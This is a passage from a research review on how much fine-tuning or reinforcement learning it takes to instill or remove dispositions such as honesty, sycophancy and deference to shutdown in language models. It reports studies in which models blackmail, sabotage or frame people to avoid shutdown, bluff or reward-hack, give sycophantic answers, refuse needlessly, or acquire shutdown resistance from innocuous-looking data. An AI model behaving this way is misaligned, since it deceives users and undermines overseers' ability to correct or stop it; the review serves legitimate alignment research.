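The rise is steady but is based on few scenarios. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 43 scenarios, so the whole increase would be six scenarios. Sycophancy showed no clear trend when Hu and colleagues used a different training method, which also taught the model to avoid the worst-rated conversations. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions alone doubled Llama's rate from 14% to 28%, an effect as large as that of the biased users.

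One table in the paper lists a sycophancy rate of 69.76% for the original Qwen model, which would mean that ordinary fine-tuning nearly eliminated its sycophancy. The decimal point is probably in the wrong place, because the overall deception rate in the same row is consistent only with a sycophancy rate of 6.98%.

### Admitting ignorance

Fine-tuning a model to answer questions in one field often makes it guess when it should admit that it doesn't know. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models can no longer tell what they know, or can still tell but stop admitting ignorance. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, which made it much worse at admitting ignorance. They then trained it on examples that answer "I don't know" where appropriate, and it regained much of the lost honesty within 60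 steps.

A simple classifier trained on the original model's internal activity to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones still worked well on the fine-tuned model without retraining. The fine-tuned model still contained the information about which questions were answerable but failed to use it in its answers.

This led Shi and colleagues to a repair method that needs only 256 examples, half about honesty and half about the new task. The method uses the examples to find parameters that matter more for honesty than for the task and that fine-tuning changed heavily. It then resets those parameters to their original values, with a small correction so that they work with the rest. This requires a copy of the model from before the damage. The 256 examples aren't a training dose, because the method doesn't train the model on them. The conventional training methods that Shi and colleagues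 compared it with used 3,000 to 9,000 examples and got slightly lower average scores.

Tests of whether a model admits ignorance also need to check how often it declines answerable questions, because a model can score well by saying "I don't know" to everything. Shi and colleagues' main measure, F1, combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines with the share of its refusals that are correct. If half of the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines every question gets an F1 of 67%.

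One conventional method, which mixed some "I don't know" examples into the HotpotQA training, had an F1 of almost exactly 67% on three tests. Shi and colleagues report that its refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions differed by only 1 to 7 points, so the model had apparently learned to decline nearly everything. On FalseQA, one of the tests, retraining on "I don't know" examples raised F1 from 57% to 69%, while the gap in refusal rates narrowed from 23 points to 21. A dose-response curve based on F1 alone would suggest that the model was learning to admit ignorance, even though it had become no better at recognizing unanswerable questions.

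### The nearest evidence on deference

Potham and Harms proposed several ways to train deference into language models, including reinforcement learning with a formal measure of corrigibility and adversarial training against attacks that try to make the model defy its operators, but their paper is a research plan and reports no experiments. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports experiments in which small agents in grid worlds were trained to accept shutdown. In its language-model experiment, the model was only told its goal, so there was no training dose to measure.

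The closest results from a large language model come from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In some situations of this kind, the unethical act would save the model from being shut down. They fine-tuned the model on different datasets and measured how often it acted unethically.

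| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with better ethical reasoning | about 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set with better reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Improving the answers at a similar dose (second to third row) cut the rate of misaligned actions by 12 percentage points, while nearly tripling the dose (third to fourth row) cut it by another two. The advice data did as well as the largest set with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens, even though in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Answer quality mattered there too. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution,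 the rate went back up to 19%.

The model trained on advice also did better than the others on a broader alignment assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, was trained on situations resembling the test. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

These results are only indirect evidence about deference. A model may refuse to blackmail an engineer because blackmail is wrong, without being any more willing to let the engineer shut it down. The most efficient dataset taught ethical reasoning, although some of its dilemmas involved subverting oversight. If anything, the experiment suggests that training on values can improve behavior that a developer might have hoped to improve by training for deference. It doesn't show which kind of training takes fewer examples, because Kutasov and colleagues did not train a model on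 acceptance of shutdown alone.

Fine-tuning on about 150 ordinary-looking examples can also instill an unwanted behavior. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 datasets that do this for eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read some of the datasets could predict the behavior only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

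The figure of 150 examples comes from unusually effective datasets, because Ye and colleagues kept the ones that worked and discarded the rest, so it doesn't show that any 150 examples would be enough to remove deference. They also set a low threshold, counting a dataset if it raised the behavior above the 95% confidence interval for the untrained model and at least three test answers showed it. Results on Kaplan's oversight questions suggest that untargeted data have a much weaker effect, since replacing half of 6,000 medical answers with harmful ones barely changed acceptance of oversight.

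A direct experiment on deference is now quite feasible. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to insert shutdown requests at different points in existing agent tasks. This would give researchers many new test situations, which is useful because fixed shutdown scenarios can leak into training data.

The experiment would also need a test for excessive deference, just as harmlessness experiments need one for needless refusals. A model that stops whenever anybody asks would score perfectly on accepting shutdown, but it should defer only to people entitled to give the order. *Corrigibility Transformation* includes a test of this distinction, in which the agent should accept an update from a designated source but disable an undesignated shutdown tile.

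### Installing a trait and removing it

Emergent misalignment seems much easier to remove than to install. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. That is 140 examples, though the paper gives the total as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

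Comparing the 6,000 examples used to misalign the model with the 120 used to realign it exaggerates the difference, because 6,000 was the size of the dataset and Wang and colleagues did not look for the smallest number that would misalign the model. About 300 random examples of bad career advice misaligned Paulo and colleagues' smaller model slightly more than the full set did, which suggests the minimum could be far lower. The models and data differ, but installing and removing misalignment may well take similar numbers of examples.

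After 180 steps of retraining, some misaligned behaviors on a broader set of tests had still not returned to their original levels. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues' models also kept some hidden misalignment after further training on ordinary conversations.

Fine-tuning can remove good traits just as easily. Wang and colleagues repeated their bad-advice experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Under supervised fine-tuning, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. GPT-4o's safety training had made it harmless in normal use but gave it little protection against 6,000 bad examples. Training on harmless data can also weaken good traits. Ordinary instructions lowered the statistics score in Hu and colleagues' study by 42 points,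 and correct medical advice cut Llama's refusals by 19 points in Kaplan's study.

One likely reason is that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples mostly changes which of a model's existing behaviors appears. Kim and Kim's base models could refuse harmful requests without any fine-tuning, and three base models complied with at most 7% of them when the prompt included examples that gave reasons. Another small adjustment may therefore be enough to replace a behavior that a small adjustment made the default.

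Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude misbehaved in their tests because, in situations its safety training did not cover, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including how AI characters behave in science fiction. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If they are right, a trait can appear quickly in situations the training covered and still be missing in others.

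Traits that a model learns quickly can still last. The improvements that Kutasov and colleagues made before reinforcement learning survived it, and the models' alignment continued to improve. How long a trait lasts depends partly on what the later training rewards.

Researchers could use a second dose-response curve to measure how well each disposition lasts through further training. They would train one copy of a model to defer and another to be kind until each scored 90% on its test, then train both on increasing amounts of the same unrelated data and record how much it took to bring each score down to 45%. Deference might take 100 examples to instill and kindness 1,000. But if deference fell to 45% after 50 unrelated examples and kindness was still above 45% after 5,000, the smaller number of examples needed to instill deference would be a poor reason to choose it.

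Repairing a trait also differs from installing it for the first time. The model that Shi and colleagues repaired still had the information it needed to recognize unanswerable questions, and GPT-4o had been well behaved before Wang and colleagues misaligned it. In both cases, most of the training that produced the trait came before the repair, so the number of repair examples doesn't include it. The experiments by Bianchi and colleagues and by Kim and Kim are closer to installing a trait, because they started from base models, but even those models had been trained on a lot of text in which people refuse bad requests.

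An experiment could estimate how much the earlier training contributes. Researchers would damage a copy of the finished model until it showed the disposition at the same rate as a base model, then fine-tune both on the same examples. If the damaged model reached 90% after 100 examples and the base model after 2,000, the earlier training would have reduced the number of examples needed to reach that level by about 1,900.

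## Reinforcement-learning steps as the dose

How much a model can learn from a reinforcement-learning step depends on how it already behaves, because it learns only from answers it produces itself. If it never gives an honest answer during training, there is no honest answer to reward, however many steps the run lasts. Steps differ in this way from supervised fine-tuning examples, which can include honest answers the model would never have written.

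Steps also differ in size between experiments. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, sampled eight answers to each of 64 prompts at every step, for a total of 512. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, sampled eight answers to each of 16 prompts, for a total of 128. A run of 100 steps therefore uses 51,200 answers in the first experiment and 12,800 in the second.

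### One step of GRPO

Both experiments used a form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method for language models. For each prompt, the training program samples a group of answers and scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, but Bottman and Oblomkov left out this step.

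Suppose an honest answer gets a reward of 1 and a dishonest one gets 0. If two of eight answers are honest, the average reward is 0.25, so each honest answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each dishonest one has −0.25. If all or none of the eight are honest, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Bottman and Oblomkov derive the average push toward honesty from one group, meaning the total advantage of its honest answers. If h is the probability that the model answers this prompt honestly and n is the size of the group, the average push is

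(n − 1) h (1 − h) × (average reward for honesty − average reward for dishonesty).

A group contains nh honest answers on average. Each of them has an expected advantage of (n − 1)/n × (1 − h) times the reward gap, because an honest answer stands out less when many of the others are honest too. Multiplying the two gives the formula. For groups of eight and a reward gap of 1, it gives these values:

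| Current rate of honest answers (h) | Groups with both kinds of answer | Average push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.007 |
| 2% | 15% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 83% | 1.12 |
| 50% | 99% | 1.75 |
| 98% | 15% | 0.14 |

With 64 prompts per step, a model that is honest half the time on every prompt learns from about 63 groups, and one that is honest 2% of the time learns from about ten. As with log-odds, the average over prompts can be misleading. A model that is honest 99% of the time on half of the prompts and 1% of the time on the rest also averages 50%, but only 8% of its groups contain both honest and dishonest answers.

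The starting rate matters much less in supervised fine-tuning. By the same derivation, training on a written honest answer raises the log-odds of honesty in proportion to 1 − h, so an example raises them almost twice as much at 2% as at 50%. A GRPO group raises them about a thirteenth as much at 2% as at 50%. If these proportions held exactly throughout training on one prompt, reaching 50% from 2% rather than from 20% would take 2.3 times as many examples, but 8.7 times as many GRPO steps. The real ratio for GRPO is probably smaller, because dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight and Adam, the usual optimizer, enlarges consistently small updates. Even so, a disposition that starts at 2% could look much harder to train than another when the dose is measured in steps, but only slightly harder when it is measured in examples.

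### Rewards that start equal and end differently

Bottman and Oblomkov studied reward schemes that sometimes reward bluffing. In one task, the model reads a Python function and says whether it is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and it earns r if a program confirms the failure and nothing otherwise. If it answers "correct", it earns b without any check, so it is always rewarded for bluffing that a buggy function is correct.

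If a fraction p of the model's failure-revealing inputs work, honesty earns an average reward of pr and bluffing earns b. The push formula predicts that training favors honesty when pr/b is above 1. For example, the ratio is 1.25 when p = 0.735, r = 0.51 and b = 0.3.

They tested this on two code models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, a 3-billion-parameter model that judged whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could answer "I don't know" to school math problems. The logic task had two levels of difficulty, each with and without earlier training that raised p, which made seven conditions in all. Honesty was the share of relevant test items on which the model gave the honest verdict or, in the math task, attempted an answer. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with honesty at 20% or below. In six conditions, they found one ratio at which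 every run collapsed and a higher one at which every run stayed honest. In four of these, the range between the two ratios included 1, and in the other two it lay below 1. Some ranges were wide, particularly for code, where they ran from 0.95 to 2.

The threshold predicts a run's final honesty better than it predicts how honesty changes during the run. The table gives honesty in percent for six runs. In the run with random rewards, the program gave an honest answer the reward r with a fixed probability equal to the model's initial p, whether or not the answer's supporting evidence was valid.

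| Task, ratio and reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 | Step 100 | Step 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, 0.80, checked | 99 | 85 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Logic, 0.95, checked | 99 | 89 | 61 | 42 | 6 | 38 | 68 |
| Logic, 0.95, random pay | 99 | 86 | 41 | 21 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Logic, 1.07, checked | 99 | 89 | 84 | 90 | 96 | 94 | – |
| Code, 1.25, checked | 66 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 39 | – |
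| Code, 2.00, checked | 66 | 50 | 82 | 80 | 81 | 74 | – |

The two runs at 0.95 began with the same model and the same expected rewards. All four seeds ended between 68% and 85% honest with a real check (the table shows the seed that fell furthest), but at 1% or less with random rewards. The check rewarded only valid evidence, so the model got better at producing it, whereas random rewards gave it no incentive to improve. With the check, its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1 before honest answers had disappeared.

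Honesty can also dip when the ratio favors it, because the training set includes correct functions. Training the model to call those functions "correct" makes it say the same about buggy ones. This effect fades once the model gives nearly the same verdict every time on correct functions, since h(1 − h) is then close to zero. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained a code model only on buggy functions at a ratio of 1.25, honesty at step 10 was 92%, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But by step 30 the model was calling every correct function buggy.

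A curve that stops early can therefore give the wrong sign for the effect. In the code run at a ratio of 2, honesty was down 16 points at step 20 and up 8 at step 100. A researcher who stopped at step 20 would have reported that this reward makes models less honest. The S-shaped dose-response curve can't describe such a run. Deference could easily dip in the same way during training that mixes the operator's shutdown orders, which the model should obey, with strangers' orders, which it shouldn't.

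Raising the reward for honesty further does not solve the problem. At a ratio of 3, the code models correctly identified 87% to 93% of buggy functions but only about half of the correct ones. Too much safety data can similarly cause needless refusals.

These results come from small models and runs of at most 200 steps, and each code result comes from a single seed. The curves also measure only what a model says, not what it can distinguish internally. In ten logic models whose honesty had collapsed, a simple classifier fitted to internal activity from before training still separated the two kinds of puzzle well. Shi and colleagues found a similar result after supervised fine-tuning.

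### Worked examples before the first step

If the obstacle is that the behavior is rare, a few written examples should help by making it common enough to reward. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, tested this on atmospheric and environmental science problems where the familiar formula no longer applies. For example, a linear approximation works for a small rise in carbon dioxide but not for a doubling.

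Their 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, never solved the problems for 14 of the formulas in 1,280 attempts at each. With reinforcement learning alone, it failed to learn 13 of the 14, whichever reward they used. They then continued one run for another 200 steps on eight formulas the model had failed to learn. It still learned none, and for seven of them, none of roughly 8,500 attempts earned a reward.

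Ran and colleagues took 17 formulas that the model rarely solved and randomly assigned each one zero, one, two or four worked examples for supervised fine-tuning, followed by the same reinforcement learning. They did this with two seeds, which gave 34 formula-seed pairs. The model learned the formula in 16 of the 26 pairs with examples and in none of the eight without. A single example raised average accuracy to only 3.3%, but this gave reinforcement learning some correct answers to reward, and accuracy then rose to 55%.

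Ran and colleagues pooled these results with a replication on another model. In all 22 cases where a model solved at least 2% of the problems after the examples, it learned the formula. When a model solves 2% of problems, about one in seven groups of eight answers contains both right and wrong ones, which seems to be enough for it to learn over a long run. However, they chose the 2% threshold after seeing the results, and 22 successes in 22 cases are compatible with a true success rate of about 87%.

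Applying the right formula is a skill, not a disposition. A model may be unable to produce a formula, but most models can already write a sentence that accepts shutdown, so the starting rate for deference will often be above zero. The arithmetic of mixed groups applies to both skills and dispositions. An experimenter who wants to compare deference with good values could therefore use written examples to bring both to the same starting rate, say 20%, and report the dose as those examples plus the reinforcement-learning steps that follow.

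### Distance from the starting model

Because steps vary so much in size and effect, researchers also measure how far training has moved a model's answers. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)),

where π(a) is the trained model's probability of giving answer a, π₀(a) is the starting model's, and the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer with the same probability. Many training methods penalize this distance, including the PPO runs in which Bhatia and colleagues saw little value drift.

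Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Doubling the gain in reward therefore took about four times the divergence. They explain that a small change to the starting model affects reward in proportion to the size of the change, while the divergence grows with the square of that size. When they scored models of different sizes with the same reward model, the curves were roughly parallel, which suggested that a small model's run could help predict a larger one's. Their reward combined helpfulness and harmlessness in one score, so a single disposition may not follow the same rule.

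An advantage of measuring dose by KL divergence is that a run with twice the learning rate and half the steps can end at the same distance from the original model. But KL divergence reflects every change in the answers, including changes in length or tone unrelated to honesty.

Measuring the dose by KL divergence doesn't remove the effect of the starting rate. Raising honesty on a prompt from 60% to 80% requires a divergence of at least 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or 0.09. Raising it from 20% to 80% requires at least 0.83, about nine times as much. A researcher can compare a run's measured divergence with this minimum to see how much of it the change in disposition required.

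### Noisy rewards and reward hacking

Errors in the reward stretch the curve along the dose axis, so the same change takes more steps. They multiply the update from each group by s − f, where s and f are here the probabilities that the checker accepts an honest and a dishonest answer. A judge's errors shrink a measured change by the same factor. If f is larger than s, training makes the model less honest. Bottman and Oblomkov point to the same rule in work by Rad and colleagues on noisy checkers. A model could therefore need fewer steps to learn deference than kindness just because deference is easier to check.

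Noise in the reward can also leave one part of a behavior intact while keeping another from improving. When honesty earned three times the reward of bluffing, Bottman and Oblomkov's logic model stayed almost completely honest whether rewards were checked or random. But its supporting evidence was valid 87% of the time with checked rewards and 77% with random ones, which was no better than at the start of training. A curve of honest verdicts alone would not have shown this difference.

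A fully random reward is a useful control because it gives the model no information about the right answer, so any change comes from the steps themselves. In a separate experiment by Ran and colleagues, ordinary training on benchmark problems raised accuracy on similar unseen problems by 24 points. The same training with a random reward changed accuracy on nine sets of problems by between −3.9 and +3.0 points.

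Reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure, makes the reward curve and the disposition curve diverge. To detect it, Bai and colleagues split their human preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained language models against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the score from the held-out reward model fell behind. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As their models moved further from their starting point, the score used in training kept rising, while the score from a second reward model standing in for human judgment rose and then fell.

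Two dispositions can reach this point at different times in one run. Some of Bai and colleagues' early models responded to any displeasure from users by telling them to seek therapy. The researchers concluded that they had trained too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. They expected harmlessness to be easier to learn, because "I can't answer that" is enough for a very good score. If so, harmlessness took fewer steps because its reward was easier to satisfy. A reward for deference would likewise take fewer steps than a reward for good values if a model could satisfy it by always stopping.

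### Traits followed step by step

The early studies that measured traits over many training steps used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer et al., 2022) found that models with more RLHF training expressed stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid shutdown. This is the closest thing to a measurement of deference across training steps, but the training did not target deference, and the researchers asked models about their preferences instead of testing whether they obeyed a shutdown order.

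*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model at intervals from 50 to 1,000 RLHF steps. Reliance on stereotypes in ambiguous questions fell as the steps increased. The link between the model's pronoun choices and the share of women in an occupation hardly changed. In law-school course admissions, the model at first favored white students over Black students with the same record. When the prompt asked it to avoid bias, it treated them equally at about 600 steps and then began to favor Black students. With added reasoning, it treated them equally at about 200 steps.

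For a trait like fairness, the right response lies in the middle of the scale, so more training can overshoot it. The number of steps needed to reach equal treatment also differed threefold between two ways of prompting the same model. A single figure for how long fairness takes to train would have hidden both the risk of overshooting and the effect of the prompt.

More recently, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 GRPO steps, using a language model as the judge (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, they trained one copy with a judge that favored the value and another with a judge that favored its opposite. They measured how often each copy agreed with users when it should have disagreed. The average gap between the paired copies was 0.3 percentage points at step 10, 1.1 at step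 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000.

That gap grew almost linearly after step 250 and did not level off, so the data can't be used to calculate a half-maximal dose. The gap is also smaller when measured against a neutral judge. Copies whose judge favored the value agreed wrongly in 39.9% of cases, compared with 37.9% for copies with a neutral judge. The remaining point of the 3-point gap came from the copies trained toward the opposite. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had also picked values likely to produce sycophancy. In a test with randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions.

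A trait can change even when the reward doesn't target it. Soubki and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic for 100 steps, rewarding only correct answers. Depending on the run, the questions came either with no suggestions or with suggestions from a user that were right 10% to 90% of the time. When tested, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with none, did not.

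Soubki and colleagues explain this with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. If s(a) is 1 when an answer shows the trait and 0 when it doesn't, and ω(a) is the answer's probability after a step divided by its probability before, then

change in the trait's rate = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers that show the trait tend to gain probability. Agreement rose because agreeing answers were often correct. If no answer shows the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait cannot change, however well it would have paid. This accounts for side effects, and it means that a deference experiment needs a control run with the same number of steps on the same tasks but no reward for deference.

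A model's measured sycophancy can fall without the model becoming more honest. In one run in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), the rate at which a user's statement changed the model's answer climbed to 40%, then fell to 8% while accuracy was at least 84%. The rate soon reached zero because the model had begun to give the same answer to every question, and accuracy dropped to 49%. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that a model may change its answer less often either because users' claims influence it less or because it now holds its original answers more firmly.

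Later in training, an honesty score may also depend more on what the model believes about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares early and late reinforcement-learning checkpoints from the line of models behind OpenAI's o3. The researchers trained copies to believe either that the grader rewarded honesty or that it rewarded finishing the task, even though the leadership wanted the reverse. The belief had little effect on how often the early checkpoint lied, but a much larger effect on the late one. Over the same training steps, measured honesty could therefore rise under one belief and fall under the other.

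## Traits that matter on different prompts

A model can be dishonest in almost any conversation, for example by inventing a fact or praising a bad essay, but it can resist shutdown only when somebody tries to shut it down. If a researcher trains one copy of a model for honesty and another for deference to shutdown on the same number of ordinary prompts, the honesty copy gets far more training relevant to its disposition.

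### The relevant share

The relevant share of a disposition is the fraction of prompts on which the disposition changes the right answer. A request for an opinion on a weak business plan is relevant to honesty, but a request to alphabetize a list is relevant to neither honesty nor deference. The table uses invented figures for a set of 10,000 ordinary prompts.

| | Honesty | Accepting shutdown |
|---|---|---|
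| Relevant share | 40% | 0.1% |
| Relevant prompts in the set | 4,000 | 10 |
| Starting rate | 90% | 20% |
| Relevant prompts the untrained model gets wrong | 400 | 8 |
| Ordinary prompts needed to find 1,000 relevant ones | 2,500 | 1,000,000 |

If the model needed 1,000 relevant examples to learn either disposition, a researcher who counted every prompt would report that accepting shutdown took 400 times as much training as honesty. The starting rates narrow this gap to 50 times, because only 400 of the 4,000 honesty examples show the model an answer it would not have given anyway, compared with 8 of the 10 shutdown examples.

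When only a small share of prompts is relevant to a trait, the amount of relevant training also varies by chance from one training set to another. Random sets of 10,000 prompts would usually contain anywhere from 4 to 17 about shutdown, and more than a third of random sets of 1,000 would contain none. Tests that use ordinary prompts also include few relevant ones, so if a model went from never accepting shutdown to always accepting it, its overall score would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

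Real relevant shares are hard to find. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), researchers at Anthropic searched conversations with Claude for values, meaning any normative consideration that seemed to influence an answer to a subjective question. According to eWeek, transparency appeared in 17.4% of 308,210 such conversations and helpfulness in 23.4%. These figures measure how often Claude expressed a value, not how often the value changed the right answer. They also leave out purely factual conversations, where a model can still lie, so the relevant share of honesty could be much higher than 17.4%.

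The share of prompts where deference matters depends on how deference is defined. Shutdown orders are rare, but corrections are common in some products. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* reports that people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, interrupt it in about 5% of turns, rising to 9% among experienced users. Many of these interruptions probably supply missing information, which even a defiant model would accept. Still, a researcher who counts accepting correction as deference will find far more relevant prompts than one who counts only accepting shutdown.

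### What a concentrated training set can teach

Writing 4,000 shutdown prompts to compare with the 4,000 honesty prompts would equalize the number of relevant examples but not their variety. Honesty prompts taken from ordinary conversation might concern recipes, tax returns or broken code. The shutdown prompts would mostly show an operator telling an agent to stop in the middle of a task. A model could learn to recognize that scene and agree politely, without becoming any more willing to accept correction in other situations.

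Dubiński and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can tie a model's behavior closely to a subject. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Training on a few thousand shutdown prompts mixed with ordinary conversation could similarly make a model defer only when a prompt resembles the shutdown prompts.

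Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured this kind of resemblance. Before fine-tuning a model on harmful data, they ran it on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts taken from real conversations, and recorded its internal activity as lists of numbers. If c is the average list for the training prompts and x is the list for one test prompt, the distance between them is

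distance = 1 − (x · c) / (|x| |c|).

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models gave more malicious answers to prompts closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance rose. For the original models it was −0.07, so the pattern came from the training.

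The link is probably weaker for any single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances. They also reported the layer of each model with the best correlation. In three of their four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a malicious answer. The fourth, insecure code, showed the same pattern without this problem.

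The format of training data affects the result even when the content stays the same. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks and insecure code as advice. The programming versions produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than the advice versions, apparently because the test questions looked more like requests for advice. A model trained for deference on agent transcripts and a model trained for kindness on chats could therefore score differently on a chat test just because of the format of their training data.

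### Training near the test and far from it

*Teaching Claude Why* provides the best evidence on how these problems affect training for good behavior, because Kutasov and colleagues compared training data that resembled their test of blackmail, sabotage and framing to different degrees. Training on scenarios close to the test cut the rate of misaligned actions from 22% to 15%. With better answers to such scenarios, the rate fell to about 3% after 29 million tokens and about 1% after 85 million. Training on 3 million tokens of advice to users also brought it to about 1%.

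When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety data consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues repeated a scaled-down version of that training on a smaller model, whose rate of misaligned actions fell slightly and leveled off early. The training data did not cover the situations in the test, so a researcher who saw only this curve might wrongly conclude that the disposition was hard to instill.

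The first scenario set, which brought the rate only to 15%, contained about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, that a judge model had checked for good behavior. Selecting transcripts instead with the model that scored answers in Anthropic's reinforcement learning was even less effective, probably because that model was also a poor judge of behavior in such scenarios.

Kutasov and colleagues got the better answers by adding instructions about values while Claude was writing them, then removing the instructions before training. In the resulting answers, Claude explained why it would not cheat, whereas in many of the earlier ones it had ignored the opportunity.

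One of the instructions tested covered only deference, telling the model to leave important decisions to people. Others covered honesty, transparency or respect for norms. The most effective instruction combined several of these and included leaving the final decision to people. The best scenario data therefore taught deference and values together, so the 3% figure can't be used to tell which was easier to train.

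Each method of writing and filtering leaves a different number of transcripts, so the improvement might have come from the amount of data. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements. The results were similar.

In one advice conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defenses should be allowed to act more often without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold and suggests ways to speed up approvals. The model has nothing at stake and takes no action, so the situation is quite unlike the test.

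### How much of the 28-fold advantage comes from the prompts

Training on advice took about 1/28 as many tokens as training on scenarios, but this ratio compares only one model of each kind, and both scored near the minimum on a single test.

Small errors in measured rates near zero change the ratio a lot. In a related experiment, Kutasov and colleagues treated rates of 1% and 2% as equal within their error bars. If the true rate after advice training were 2%, about 43 million tokens of scenarios would match it, judging by interpolation between the two scenario results, and the ratio would be 14. If the true rate were 3%, the ratio would be about 10. The ratio could also be higher than 28, since fewer than 3 million tokens of advice might have worked just as well.

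The ratio also depends on whether it counts tokens or conversations. The scenario transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens. The power-grid conversation, which Kutasov and colleagues chose at random as an example, is about 900 words long, or perhaps 1,200 tokens. If that length is typical, the advice data contained about 2,500 conversations and the large scenario set about 28,000, a ratio of about 11 to 1.

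The answers differed as well as the prompts. Claude wrote the advice answers under instructions based on Anthropic's constitution and then rewrote them, but it did not rewrite the scenario answers. The table shows the rate of misaligned actions for each combination, with about 30 million tokens of scenarios and 3 million of advice.

| Answers in the training data | Scenarios like the test | Advice to users |
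|---|---|---|
| Model behaves well | 15% | – |
| Written under added instructions | 3% | 19% |
| Written under added instructions, then rewritten | – | 1% |

Without rewritten answers, training on the advice data barely lowered the rate from its starting value of 22%. Skipping a separate step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only from 1% to 2%. The quality of the answers therefore explains much of the result, and moving the dilemma from the model to the user was not enough by itself. Testing how much the choice of prompts contributed would require rewriting the scenario answers in the same way and training a model on 3 million tokens of them. If that model also reached 1%, the advice prompts would have no advantage on this test.

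The prompts might still matter on other tests. The model trained on advice also did best on the broader alignment assessment, and Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misalignment on this kind of assessment. We can't calculate a counterpart to the 28-fold ratio there, because neither amount of scenario data did as well as the advice data.

Sample efficiency therefore depends on the combination of disposition, dataset and test. Kutasov and colleagues' scenario data were fairly efficient at preventing blackmail in similar scenarios but inefficient at improving behavior elsewhere. Likewise, a finding that deference takes fewer examples to instill than kindness would be specific to the datasets and tests used.

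### Tools that the model never uses

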